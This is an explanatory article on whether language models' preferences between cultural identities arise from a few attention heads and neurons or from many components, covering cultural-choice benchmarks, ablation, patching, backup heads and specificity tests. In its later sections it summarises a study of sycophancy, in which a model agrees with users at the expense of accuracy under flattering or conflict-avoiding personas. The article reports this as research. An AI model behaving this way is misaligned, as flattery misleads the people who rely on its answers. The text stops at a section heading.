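# Where language models' preferences between cultural identities come from: a few attention heads and neurons, or many components

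## What a preference between cultural identities is, and where in a model it could arise

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. When a prompt offers options that belong to different cultures, those probabilities often favour one of them. For example, a question might say that a festival needs someone to speak on Feng Shui and that two presenters have equal experience. The model must choose (a) the Chinese person, (b) the Caucasian American or (c) either. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, found that models mostly answer (c). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it, want to know which parts of the model shift the probabilities towards that answer, and whether a few units account for most of the shift or many units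 each contribute a little.

Researchers need to define what those units are supposed to produce before looking for them. The Feng Shui answer depends on several things that they often treat as one.

A preference differs from cultural knowledge, which is what a model can correctly state about a culture in reply to a direct question. When the question leaves out the festival and asks which of the two people has the closer tie to Feng Shui, models generally answer correctly, so ignorance does not explain the answer "either". A preference also differs from a default country, which a model has if it behaves as though the prompt had named a particular country when it named none. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports that this default is the United States for three models. Such a model may say that people eat eggs for breakfast because it is answering as if asked about America, without any leaning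 towards Americans.

Favouring one group over another is a separate matter, and whether it is warranted depends on the reason. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, designed the test set behind the festival question to separate warranted from unwarranted favouring. Half of its 2,000 questions concern a practice with significance for one of the two groups, such as Feng Shui or a Lakota war bonnet, and the correct answer distinguishes between the groups. The other half concern something neutral, such as cryptocurrency trading, and the correct answer treats the groups alike. Choosing the Chinese person to speak on Feng Shui is therefore warranted, but there is no reason to favour the Caucasian American as a speaker on cryptocurrency. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 took equal treatment as the ideal, so a model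 that ignored group differences would do well on them.

The answer key embeds a value judgement, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge by classing these questions as normative, unlike descriptive questions, which facts can settle. Someone who thinks the festival should toss a coin can still use the data. Floro and Benedetto do roughly that, trying to explain the choice without judging whether it is desirable.

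Cultural identity preference is a model's systematic tendency to choose one cultural identity, or the option tied to it, over another when the prompt offers both. The definition covers both warranted and unwarranted favouring, but excludes cultural knowledge and the model's default country. This distinction matters when researchers disable parts of a model. If disabling one unit makes the model pick the Chinese presenter less often, the unit may have carried the fact that Feng Shui is Chinese, a guess about where the festival takes place, or the preference itself. The drop in the score would look the same in each case.

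How closely a model matches survey data is also different from which cultural identity it prefers, because a model could imitate Chinese respondents badly and still pick the Chinese option whenever one was available. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) measured the match with survey data by comparing an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with World Values Survey answers. None of the models matched its home population best, and the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst on Chinese respondents.

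### Measuring the lean

Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCo*, give the definition an operational form. They start from everyday questions about food, family and leisure, strip out the country name, and offer four answers from four different cultures, all of them acceptable. For "What do people usually have for breakfast?" the options are eggs (United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (United Kingdom), and the model never sees the key that links options to cultures. The benchmark has 304 such questions and a set $C$ of 12 cultures. Because some cultures appear more often than others, each culture's share corrects for exposure:

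$$\text{share}(c)=\frac{\text{selections}(c)/\text{appearances}(c)}{\sum_{c'}\text{selections}(c')/\text{appearances}(c')}$$

A model with no preference gives every culture a share of $1/|C|$, here 1/12, or 0.083. Arora and colleagues count a systematic departure from that share as bias when no instruction or context prompts it.

The study tested six models, among them Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, the British option had a 0.182 share of the choices and the American option 0.170, together about 35%, while Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria had 0.030 each. These shares understate how lopsided the individual choices are, because each question offers only four of the twelve cultures. If all twelve appeared equally often, the shares would mean that the models chose the British option in about 55% of the questions that offered it and the Ethiopian option in about 9%,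 compared with 25% for an average option.

Arora and colleagues then told the models where the user lives, which raised the rate at which they chose that place's option to between 43% and 57%, depending on the model. Chance would give 25%. Adding that the user wants a locally appropriate choice raised the rate to between 50% and 66%. This context helped most for cultures the models already favoured, so the gap between the most and least favoured cultures grew in all six models. Even with both cues, the models did not choose the Northern Nigerian option 59% of the time.

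In another condition, the prompt named no location but stated one fact per option, such as "Porridge is a common breakfast in West Java". The facts hardly changed the models' choices. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of choices with and without the facts, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 bit when they do not overlap, stayed below 0.02 bits for every model, although Ethiopia's small share rose from 0.030 to 0.045. Arora and colleagues conclude that the preference is deeply entrenched in the weights.

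The design doesn't fully support that conclusion. If a model assumes without saying so that its user is American, reading that eggs are popular in America gives it more reason to choose eggs, not less. An assumed default country therefore explains the result about as well as a preference does. The location hints are better evidence of a preference, because naming a country should override an assumed one, and it removed only part of the lean. But the remaining lean is largest for Northern Nigeria, Ethiopia and Assam, where the models probably know least about what people eat. No condition supplied both the location and the facts, which would have distinguished a persistent preference from a lack of knowledge. The 35% figure is good evidence of a lean in the output, but it doesn't show how much of that lean is a preference in the strict sense.

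In multiple-choice tests, models also favour particular letters and positions. Arora and colleagues rotate the four options through four orders, so that each culture's option appears equally often at A, B, C and D and a habit of answering "B" favours no culture. They rotate the list of facts separately. Models chose the option whose fact came first in 28% to 42% of cases, against 25% by chance. When only the order of the facts changed, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same culture in all four orders in 69% of scenarios, and GPT-5.4 Nano did so in 36%. Random picking would give 1.6%, so the content of the options affects many choices. But for GPT-5.4 Nano, the answer changed with the order of the facts in nearly two-thirds of scenarios, and an experiment with a single fixed order would have recorded all of those answers as cultural preference.

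### How much the preference moves

Rotating options checks the format. Whether a preference survives a change of task is a harder test, and one of the most striking claims about preferences between nationalities did not undergo it at first. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a utility (a number that ranks outcomes by how often the model picks them) to the choices. For $N$ lives saved in country $X$ they fitted the curve

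$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

and read off exchange rates by asking what numbers of lives in two countries had equal utility. GPT-4o came out trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Because of the logarithm, the exchange rate between two countries with the same slope $a$ is $e^{(b_X-b_Y)/a}$, which grows exponentially with the gap in fitted utility. A rate of ten to one corresponds to a gap of $2.3a$, and shrinking that gap by $0.7a$ halves the rate. A fairly small change in the model's choices can therefore change the exchange rate a lot.

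Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, looked for such shifts by varying the deployment context, meaning the task the model is doing when it makes the choice. They had five models choose between countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, or with no task. The choices covered 15 countries and six traits, some subjective (which country has "better vibes") and some factual (life expectancy). They presented each pair of countries in both orders, 20 times per context. They then compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and found different choices in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Subjective traits shifted more often (40%) than factual ones (31%), though 31% is surprisingly high for questions with published answers.

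To check whether the shifts were noise, they took one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and varied the wording or the sampling temperature (the randomness of its output) instead of the context. Changing the context produced significant shifts in 37% of that model's comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for temperature. Relative to its own average, every model favoured countries of the Global South more when writing the video-blog script and countries of the Global North more when it had no task. Most audits use bare questions, so they measure each model near the end of its range that most favours the Global North.

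Exchange rates between outcomes also changed with context. Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, and compared the ratio of two outcomes' utilities across contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. The median is less affected than the extremes by utilities near zero, which make a ratio very large when they are in the denominator. The money a model would trade for a human life varied by a factor of about 1.9. These results don't refute the ten-to-one figure, which came from a different calculation on different models, but they suggest treating it as one measurement under one framing. The coarse order of outcomes changed little, with rankings from different contexts correlating at 0.96 on average. But that mostly reflects models consistently putting saving a life above receiving money and money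 above debt, so it is little evidence about how they rank nationalities.

Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge an ambiguity that they do not resolve. When a model picks Kenya in a video-blog script and France in a bare question, either its preference or its prediction of what the reader wants to hear may have changed.

All this makes the responsible units hard to find. The usual method averages each unit's effect over many prompts, which is misleading when the effect changes sign. For example, a unit might push the choice between France and Kenya by 0.8 towards France in news articles and by 0.6 towards Kenya in video scripts. Over equal numbers of each, its average effect is 0.1 towards France, so it ranks below a unit that pushes by 0.2 every time. The ambiguity about readers adds another difficulty. If the format changes the model's prediction of the audience rather than its preference between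 countries, a search for country preference may find units that respond to the words "video script".

There is also evidence that a model can use different components when the phrasing changes, even if its behaviour stays the same. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied circuits, which are small sets of connected components thought to carry out a behaviour. Their simplest case was subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, an old model with relatively few components. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences built on different templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with heavy overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach, since nobody can try every phrasing. Their plots of this variation cover only two small models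 and three grammatical or arithmetical tasks, so the general claim is still a conjecture. Still, a preference that reverses between a news article and a script seems no more likely to have one fixed circuit than agreement, which has a right answer.

### The parts of a transformer and how they add up

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the words "the Chinese person" can copy information from "Feng Shui" earlier in the text. Each layer also has a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. Its internal activations are called neurons, and each active neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream in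 proportion to its activation. These heads and neurons are the main candidates for where a preference between cultural identities arises.

Write $e$ for the vector the stream starts from at the last position, $o_h$ for what head $h$ adds there, $n_j$ for the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ for its fixed vector. The final state of the stream is a sum:

$$r=e+\sum_h o_h+\sum_j n_j w_j$$

The model scores each possible next token by multiplying $r$ with a vector $u$ that belongs to that token. For a choice between options A and B, the log-odds are then

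$$s=\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=(u_A-u_B)\cdot e+\sum_h (u_A-u_B)\cdot o_h+\sum_j n_j\,(u_A-u_B)\cdot w_j$$

if one leaves out constant terms and treats the model's final rescaling of $r$ as fixed. Every head and neuron has its own term, and the preference is their total. A score of 1, which means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for option A, can come from one head that contributes 1.0 or from a hundred heads that contribute 0.01 each. Nothing in the output distinguishes the two. The terms also miss something, because whatever a head adds to the stream changes what later heads and neurons read. Its full effect can be much larger or smaller than its own term.

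Experimenters therefore need to intervene in the model's computation. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a component, connection or direction during a run, for instance by setting a head's output to zero or to its average over other prompts, and measure how the model's output changes. Edge knockout is a narrower ablation that blocks one head's attention from one set of tokens to another, say from "the Chinese person" to "Feng Shui", and leaves the rest of the head working. In activation patching, experimenters copy an internal activation from one run into another, such as from a prompt with a Chinese presenter into one with a Cambodian presenter, to see whether the second run's answer changes to match the first's. In steering, they add to or amplify an internal activation to push the output one way, often by adding a vector computed from contrasting prompts.

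Damage almost anywhere in a network can lower a score, so careful studies use a matched random control, applying the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen components from the same layers. Even with that control, a drop in score shows only that the output depended on the targeted components when they were removed in that way.

### Localised or distributed, and in which units

A behaviour is localised when a few components account for most of it. To make this exact, we fix the prompts, the score $s$, the kind of ablation and the list of $n$ components. Let $s_K$ be the score after ablating a set $K$ of these components, and let the loss be $1-s_K/s$. The behaviour is localised to $K$ if $K$ contains a small fraction of the $n$ components, ablating $K$ causes a loss well above one half, and ablating matched random sets causes a far smaller loss. A 15% loss from ablating three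 heads can be a real effect, but it leaves 85% of the behaviour unexplained.

Wu and colleagues use the converse measure, faithfulness, which is the fraction of the behaviour that remains when they keep the circuit running and patch everything outside it with activations from a contrasting prompt. A small circuit with a faithfulness near 1 suffices for the behaviour on those prompts, though other parts of the model may also suffice.

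A behaviour is distributed when many components each contribute a little, or when several can substitute for one another. The word refers to at least three arrangements, which give quite different results in experiments.

If 200 heads each contribute 0.5% of the score, and later layers do not compensate for removed heads, removing one head lowers the score by 0.5% and removing twenty lowers it by 10%. The loss grows steadily with the number of heads removed, and no small set has a disproportionate effect.

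Suppose either of two heads can produce the whole preference, but the second is a backup that acts only when the first is inactive. Ablating either one alone would leave the preference intact, so a study that removes heads one at a time would find that neither matters. Removing both would localise the preference to the pair, so whether it counts as distributed depends partly on the experiment. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) offers a hint that real models contain such backups. On a task where the model must work out which of two named people received something, head 2 of layer 3 carried nearly the same signal under one word order as head 7 of layer 4 did under the other. This makes substitution plausible, but it doesn't show that one head takes over when the other is removed.

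A preference could also depend on a single direction that many components write to. A direction is a vector in the residual stream along which some property varies, such as how strongly the text so far points to one nationality. If two hundred heads each added a small amount along it, removing any one head would have almost no effect, but subtracting the stream's component along that direction would eliminate the preference. Mazeika and colleagues have evidence of something similar. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a layer's activations, to predict the utilities they had fitted to a model's choices. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the information can be read linearly from the activations, but not which heads or neurons put it there, or whether the model uses it when it chooses.

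So the same preference can be localised in one description and distributed in another. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show how much the choice of unit can affect the result, using six tasks unrelated to culture. For each prompt, they took the most important 10% of units and measured what share of them were also in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts for the same task. The median share was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were individual neurons. Their models have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks but hundreds of thousands of neurons. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so the same block can be important for every prompt even if the important neurons inside it differ.

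The coarse result was also barely task-specific under one of their two methods for ranking units. Ablating the heads and blocks found for a task reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating those found for other tasks, so the method had largely located components that all the tasks rely on. A few MLP blocks that seem to produce a cultural preference might likewise be blocks that all tasks rely on. Ablating the blocks found for an unrelated task would reveal this, but ablating a matched random set would not, because random blocks are not the ones that tasks share.

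## What removing a component can and cannot prove

An ablation needs several checks, including a comparison with an unrelated task, before it counts as evidence about a preference. Without them, an experiment can make a distributed preference look localised, or miss a head that produces most of it.

### An ablation step by step

Experimenters first choose a score for the behaviour. For the festival question, it could be the log-odds of the Chinese presenter over the Caucasian American, or of the Chinese presenter over the answer "either". If removing a head makes the model choose "either" more often and both presenters less often, the second score falls but the first may not change. Counting answers is cruder still, because the log-odds can fall from 3.0 to 0.1 without changing any answer.

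They then rank the components by their influence on the score. The direct method ablates or patches components one at a time, which takes a separate run for each. With hundreds of thousands of neurons this is too slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. If component $c$ has activation $a_c(x)$ on a prompt $x$ and $a_c(x')$ on a contrasting prompt $x'$, the estimated effect of patching it is

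$$\hat e_c=\bigl(a_c(x')-a_c(x)\bigr)\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_c}$$

which is the change in activation multiplied by the rate at which the score $s$ responds to it. Li and Subramani used two refinements of this formula. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, and RelP changes how the gradient passes back through the network. For the same task in the same model, the lists of heads and MLP blocks from the two methods had an average overlap of only 0.23 (the number of components on both lists divided by the number on either). The lists that EAP-IG produced for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The ranking method affected the list more than the task did.

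Next, experimenters remove the top-ranked components and measure the score again on prompts they did not use for the ranking. Among hundreds of heads, a few will look important by chance on any set of prompts, and reusing those prompts would overstate the effect of removing them. Li and Subramani ranked components on 1,000 prompts per task and tested the ablations on 200 others.

The matched random control enters at this point. Li and Subramani define the necessity of a set $S$ as

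$$\text{necessity}(S)=\frac{\text{acc}(R)-\text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)}$$

where $\text{acc}(S)$ is the model's accuracy after removing $S$, $R$ is a random set with the same number of heads and of MLP blocks, and $\text{acc}(\varnothing)$ is the accuracy of the intact model. If accuracy is 90% at first, 80% without the random set and 35% without $S$, the necessity is 0.5. Ignoring the control would give 0.61.

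A random control also needs enough components outside the set being tested. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the set that EAP-IG found for addition contains about 24 of them, which leaves only two for the control. The necessity figure for such a set partly reflects that removing nearly every MLP block is a more severe intervention than the control.

Finally, experimenters should check that the model still answers sensibly. Suppose a model gives the British option a probability of 60% and the Ethiopian option 3%, and after an ablation gives each of them 0.02% and the rest to unrelated tokens. The model has stopped answering the question, so the fall in log-odds from 3.0 to 0 doesn't show that the ablation removed a preference. Adding up the probabilities of all the offered options or testing the model on unrelated questions would reveal this problem.

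### What to put in a component's place

Experimenters can replace a head's output with zero (zero ablation), its average over other prompts (mean ablation), its value on a contrasting prompt (resample ablation), or a constant chosen to harm the model's predictions as little as possible (optimal ablation).

These methods can give different results for the same head. Suppose a question offers a Chinese and a Lakota presenter, and a head adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the Chinese presenter when the topic is Feng Shui but subtracts 0.5 when it is a war bonnet. Its average over equal numbers of both prompts is +0.5. If the contributions of later layers stay the same, then on the Feng Shui prompt zero ablation lowers the log-odds by 1.5, mean ablation lowers them by 1.0, and resampling from the war-bonnet prompt lowers them by 2.0. All three figures are correct, but each compares the head's output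 with a different alternative: zero, its average output, or its output on the other topic.

The difference is sharper for a head that favours the same culture in every prompt. If a head always adds 1.0 to the log-odds of the British option, zero ablation removes this contribution, while mean and resample ablation put it back. An experimenter who used only mean ablation could conclude that the head plays no part in the preference. Zero ablation can also mislead, because a head may never output zero in normal use. Later layers may then malfunction because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because they lack the head's information.

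Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and found little change. For sets of heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under mean ablation and the original method had a correlation of 0.97. Results for neurons were less stable. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, the average necessity of the sets that RelP found fell from 0.49 to 0.36. But the right answers in these tasks vary from prompt to prompt, so a constant push towards one answer would do little for accuracy. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the two methods would also agree about a preference that favours the same culture in every prompt.

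### One margin, three arrangements

Suppose three models each score the British option 3.0 logits higher than the Ethiopian one. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the log-odds, so the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of the British option.

In the one-head model, a single main head supplies the whole margin. In the backup model, a main head also supplies the whole margin, and a backup head adds nothing unless the main head is ablated, in which case it supplies the whole margin instead. In the 300-head model, each head adds 0.01. The table gives the margin that remains after each ablation. The "second" head is the backup head in the backup model, and the "main" and "second" heads are any two heads in the 300-head model.

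| Heads removed | One-head model | Backup model | 300-head model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Main head only | 0.00 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Second head only | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Both | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.98 |

Removing one head at a time identifies the one-head model but barely separates the other two. A margin of 3.00 gives the British option a 95.26% probability when there are two options, and a margin of 2.99 gives it 95.21%. If the effect of removing a head varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, it would take about 1,600 prompts for an average effect of 0.01 to be twice its standard error. Removing both heads distinguishes the two models, because the margin in the backup model drops to zero.

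If $L$ is the loss in the margin after an ablation, the interaction between heads $i$ and $j$ is

$$I(i,j)=L(i,j)-L(i)-L(j)$$

The interaction is 3.0 for the two heads in the backup model and zero in the other two models. It can also be negative. If two heads form a chain, where the second can use only what the first passes on, removing either head or both loses the same 3.0, so the interaction is −3.0.

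Finding the right pair of heads takes a lot of computation. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, has 512 heads and so 130,816 pairs, and no paired ablation would remove a preference with two backups. Ranking heads by single ablations doesn't shorten the search, since both heads in the backup model would score zero. Each head's own term in the sum that makes up the log-odds takes less computation to find and can provide a clue. For the main head in the backup model, that term is 3.0, although removing the head changes nothing. A large direct contribution with a small ablation effect suggests that something later in the network compensates.

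### Evidence that components interact

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found backup heads in GPT-2 small that took over when they disabled the heads that normally copied a name into the answer. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the direct contribution of layers with the effect of ablating them and found that later layers often compensated for part of what was removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced some of the repair to later neurons and some to the model's final rescaling. Removing a head can shorten the residual-stream vector, and the rescaling then enlarges what is left. The repair was usually incomplete, unlike that of the backup model in the table.

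Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, measured how attention heads in GPT-2 small interact in their effects on gender bias. They used sentences such as "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she", which can continue in a way that fits a stereotype or contradicts it. For 36 heads from three layers, singly and in pairs, they replaced the attention weights with those from the same sentence with "he" in place of "she". They then measured the change in the ratio between the probabilities of the two continuations. Some pairs had a larger effect than the sum of their heads' separate effects, and others had a smaller one.

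Part of that pattern could come from the score. It is a ratio, so if each of two heads independently raises it by 10%, together they raise it by 21%, and the extra 1% looks like an interaction. A second comparison is harder to attribute to the score. If effects added up, the heads with the largest individual effects would form the best set of any given size. For a single sentence, the same would be true if effects multiplied. Yan and colleagues compared that set with one they built step by step, each time adding the head that had the largest effect in combination with those already chosen. With 40% of the heads in GPT-2 medium, the step-by-step set changed the ratio by 0.237 and the set of individually strongest heads changed it by 0.205. With 10% of the heads in GPT-2 small, on a different set of sentences, the figures were 0.111 and 0.108. So heads interact, but in these models the individually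 strongest heads still produce most of the effect of the step-by-step set.

The gap looked far larger in Llama-3.2-1B, where a gradient-based joint search reached 2.747 with at most 40% of the heads, compared with 0.415 for the individually strongest heads. But the score has no upper limit, so a few of the 160 sentences could account for much of the 2.747 average.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found interactions within sycophancy, a preference-like tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They tested Gemma-2-9B-it on 948 situations with social pressure to agree, using a system prompt that set one of three personas. One persona agrees to keep the peace, another flatters to win approval, and the third fears conflict. Of the 96 heads they tested, 26 mattered more for the peace-keeping persona than for the others, and none was selective for either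 of the other two.

Jain and colleagues found that ablating two of those heads together, numbers 9 and 3 in layer 22, did much more damage than ablating either alone. They interpret this as a sign that the two heads do complementary work. In another group, ablating a second head added little to the damage from the first, which they attribute to the heads compensating for one another.

The toy example is a reason for caution about both labels. If two heads can substitute for each other, removing both should do far more damage than the sum of removing each alone, so the "cooperating" pair may be the one that contains a backup. The comparison has to be with the sum because removing two independent heads would also do more damage than removing either one. If a second removal adds little, the heads could form a chain, or a third head could compensate for the loss of both. The experiment shows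 that these heads don't act independently, but not how they are connected. It also concerns a small part of the behaviour, since ablating all the top heads for the peace-keeping persona together produced less than 5% of the disruption attributable to the whole layer.

### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it reduces the behaviour while the rest of the network runs normally. It is sufficient if putting its activation into a run that lacks the behaviour produces the behaviour. In the backup model, the main head is sufficient for the preference but not necessary. In the 300-head model, no single head is necessary or sufficient.

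Jain and colleagues found a similar split for directions. They took eight directions in the residual stream that captured how a persona shifted the model's activations, and added the average shift along these directions to runs with a neutral prompt. This reproduced 98% of the behavioural change for the flattering persona and 86% for the peace-keeping one. They then removed the directions from runs with the persona and calculated

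$$\text{necessity}=\frac{D_{\text{removed}}-D_{\text{random}}}{D_{\text{layer}}-D_{\text{random}}}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the next-token probabilities moved. The subscripts refer to removing the chosen directions, removing random ones, and zeroing the entire layer. The result stayed below 0.07 for every persona.

They attribute this to redundancy, which would explain it. The experiment's design also lowers the figure. They removed the directions at only one layer and only at the last token, so later heads could have retrieved the same information from earlier tokens. The denominator is also hard to match, because zeroing a layer destroys much besides sycophancy.

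Testing both properties on the same prompt avoids comparing such different measures. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, did this for a preference with no wrong choice, by asking models for a number between 1 and 30. Among the thirty possible answers, Qwen3-4B gave 79% of the probability to 17. They found a neuron in layer 29 that strongly influenced this choice. With a range of 1 to 40 and new wordings of the request, the model gave 17 in only 2% of sampled replies, but setting the neuron to zero raised this to 77%. None of 100 random neurons with equally long output vectors increased the probability of 17 by more than 0.003. This control is weaker than it sounds, because a neuron with a long output vector adds little to the residual stream if its activation is low.

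Huang and Liu then took a prompt whose answer changed from 17 to 15 when they raised the neuron's activation just before the model answered. Both numbers begin with the same digit, and the edit ended before the model processed that digit. The change in the second digit therefore had to come from the keys and values the model had stored for earlier positions. Keys affect how much attention a position receives, and values hold the information that heads copy from it. In a transfer test, they copied some of these stored states from the edited run into the unedited one to see whether the answer became 15. In a rescue test, they copied the corresponding ones from the unedited run into the edited one to see whether the answer returned to 17.

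Copying the states from layers 32 and 33 between the unedited and edited runs shifted the log-odds between 7 and 5 as the second digit by about 68% of the difference between the runs, in both directions. Copying unedited states into the edited run restored the answer 17, but copying edited states into the unedited run did not produce 15. The unedited run had favoured 7 by 0.390 and the edited run had favoured 5 by only 0.030, so shifts of nearly equal size changed the favoured digit only in the edited run. Someone who counted only changed answers would have concluded that the stored states were necessary for the edit's effect but not sufficient, although they carried the same share of it in both directions.

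The experiment also shows that later layers can change how important a head appears. Head 26 of layer 33 and the other 31 heads in that layer combined made almost equal direct contributions to the second digit, about 0.02 each. The final effect, however, was 0.153 for head 26 and 0.034 for the rest combined. When Huang and Liu held the outputs of the next two MLP blocks fixed, this gap shrank from 0.119 to 0.002. Those blocks had therefore amplified head 26's contribution far more than that of the other heads, so an ablation measures a head's direct contribution together with later layers' responses to it.

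All these figures come from one prompt, which Huang and Liu chose because its answer changed. Its log-odds between 17 and 15 were unusually small, at 0.39, compared with a median of 19.8 across the 18 prompts in the set. On a new wording with a much larger margin, the same neuron and head still had effects in the same direction, but the answer was always 17.

### Specific to the behaviour

Specificity means that removing a component harms the behaviour in question more than other behaviours, or that it does more harm than removing the components found for other behaviours. Li and Subramani measured the second version. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the set found for task $B$. With six tasks, the specificity gap is

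$$\Delta_A^A-\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Their tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, working out which of two people received something, picking an object's colour from a passage, and answering two sets of science exam questions, one easy and one hard. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, along with Qwen3-4B.

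Heads and MLP blocks recurred across prompts for the same task far more than neurons did, though less under a stricter test. When Li and Subramani counted only the heads and blocks in the top 10% for all 1,000 prompts, these made up an average of 38.5% of each prompt's list. Neurons were more specific at these settings. Under EAP-IG, the specificity gap was 29.4 percentage points for neurons and 0.7 for heads and blocks.

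How much this matters for a claim about a few heads depends on what the sets contained. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top 10% of heads and blocks included on average between 17 and 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks, depending on the task. Removing that many would damage almost any ability, so low specificity was almost inevitable. In the two Gemma models, RelP selected a much larger share of heads than EAP-IG, and the gap rose from about 1 point to 13. The result is strong evidence against broad sets of MLP blocks but weaker evidence against a proposal that names three or four heads. Addition also had distinctive components. Ablating those in the addition set but not in another task's set removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

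However, these searches also find general-purpose heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three heads appeared in the sets for all six tasks. One of these heads, head 10 of layer 4, is an attention sink, a head that directs most of its attention to a token with little content. It gave 7.9 times as much attention to the marker that opens the text as to the body of the prompt. The other two heads attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task.

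A head of that last kind could easily be mistaken for a source of cultural preference. In the festival question, it would attend to "Feng Shui", and ablating it would lower the score for the Chinese presenter, but it would do a similar job in arithmetic. To test whether the head is specific to cultural preference, an experimenter could ablate it and ask the model directly which person has the closer tie to Feng Shui, then ask for a choice with no cultural content, such as between presenters with different amounts of experience. If the head is specific to the preference, ablating it should leave both answers largely intact.

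### When a null result means something

An ablation that changes nothing is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect. Gemma 2 2B answered 51% of the held-out true-or-false questions correctly, about what guessing would give, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy much. Likewise, researchers can't find the components behind a preference by testing prompts on which the model has no preference.

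The choice of components can also hide an effect. Li and Subramani repeated their search in Gemma 2 2B using features, which are directions that a separate network learns to extract from the activations. On the task of working out who received something, accuracy stayed at 100% after they ablated the 256 features that were important for at least half the prompts. But when they ablated the most important features for each prompt separately, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Ablating only shared units could likewise miss a cultural preference if different units handled Feng Shui and war bonnets.

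Experimenters can guard against this with a positive control, a test on an effect they know exists. Huang and Liu swapped all the stored states that their edit had altered and reproduced the other run's second-digit probabilities and answer exactly. Because their procedure could carry the whole effect, it was meaningful that smaller swaps carried only part of it. For a cultural preference, an experimenter could add a vector to one head's output to shift the margin by 0.5, then check whether the search finds that head. If it doesn't, its failure to find natural heads of similar strength is no evidence that none exist.

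### Why a successful edit does not locate a preference

Even when there is good evidence that a component matters for a behaviour, it may be a poor place to edit the model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) used a form of activation patching to find the layers that mattered most for recalling a fact, and rewrote facts by changing weights there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that a layer's patching score barely predicted how well an edit to that layer would work. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found that optimised edits to randomly chosen attention heads worked about as well as edits to heads selected by a localisation method.

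The imaginary models help explain this. In the 300-head model, an experimenter can cancel the preference by making one head subtract 3.0 from the margin, even though that head supplied only 0.01 of it. In the backup model, deleting the head that supplies the entire preference leaves the preference unchanged. An edit shows where the output is easy to change, which may not be where the preference normally comes from.

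For example, setting Huang and Liu's neuron to zero made 17 the most common reply for the range 1 to 40, so the neuron strongly controls the choice. To see how much of the natural variation it carries, they compared ordinary requests for a number with requests to choose uniformly at random, which produced very different answers. They copied the neuron's activation from one kind of run into the other and measured progress towards the other run's probabilities, where 0 means no progress and 1 means a complete match. Progress was 0.009, 0.017 and 0.001 in the three Qwen3 models they tested, each with its own selected neuron. In a similar experiment in Qwen3-4B, copying the whole residual stream at layer 29 gave 0.42, while copying the neuron alone gave −0.06. Some individual swaps had substantial effects, but in both directions, and on average the neuron carried almost none of the difference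 between the two kinds of request.

### Results that would favour each answer

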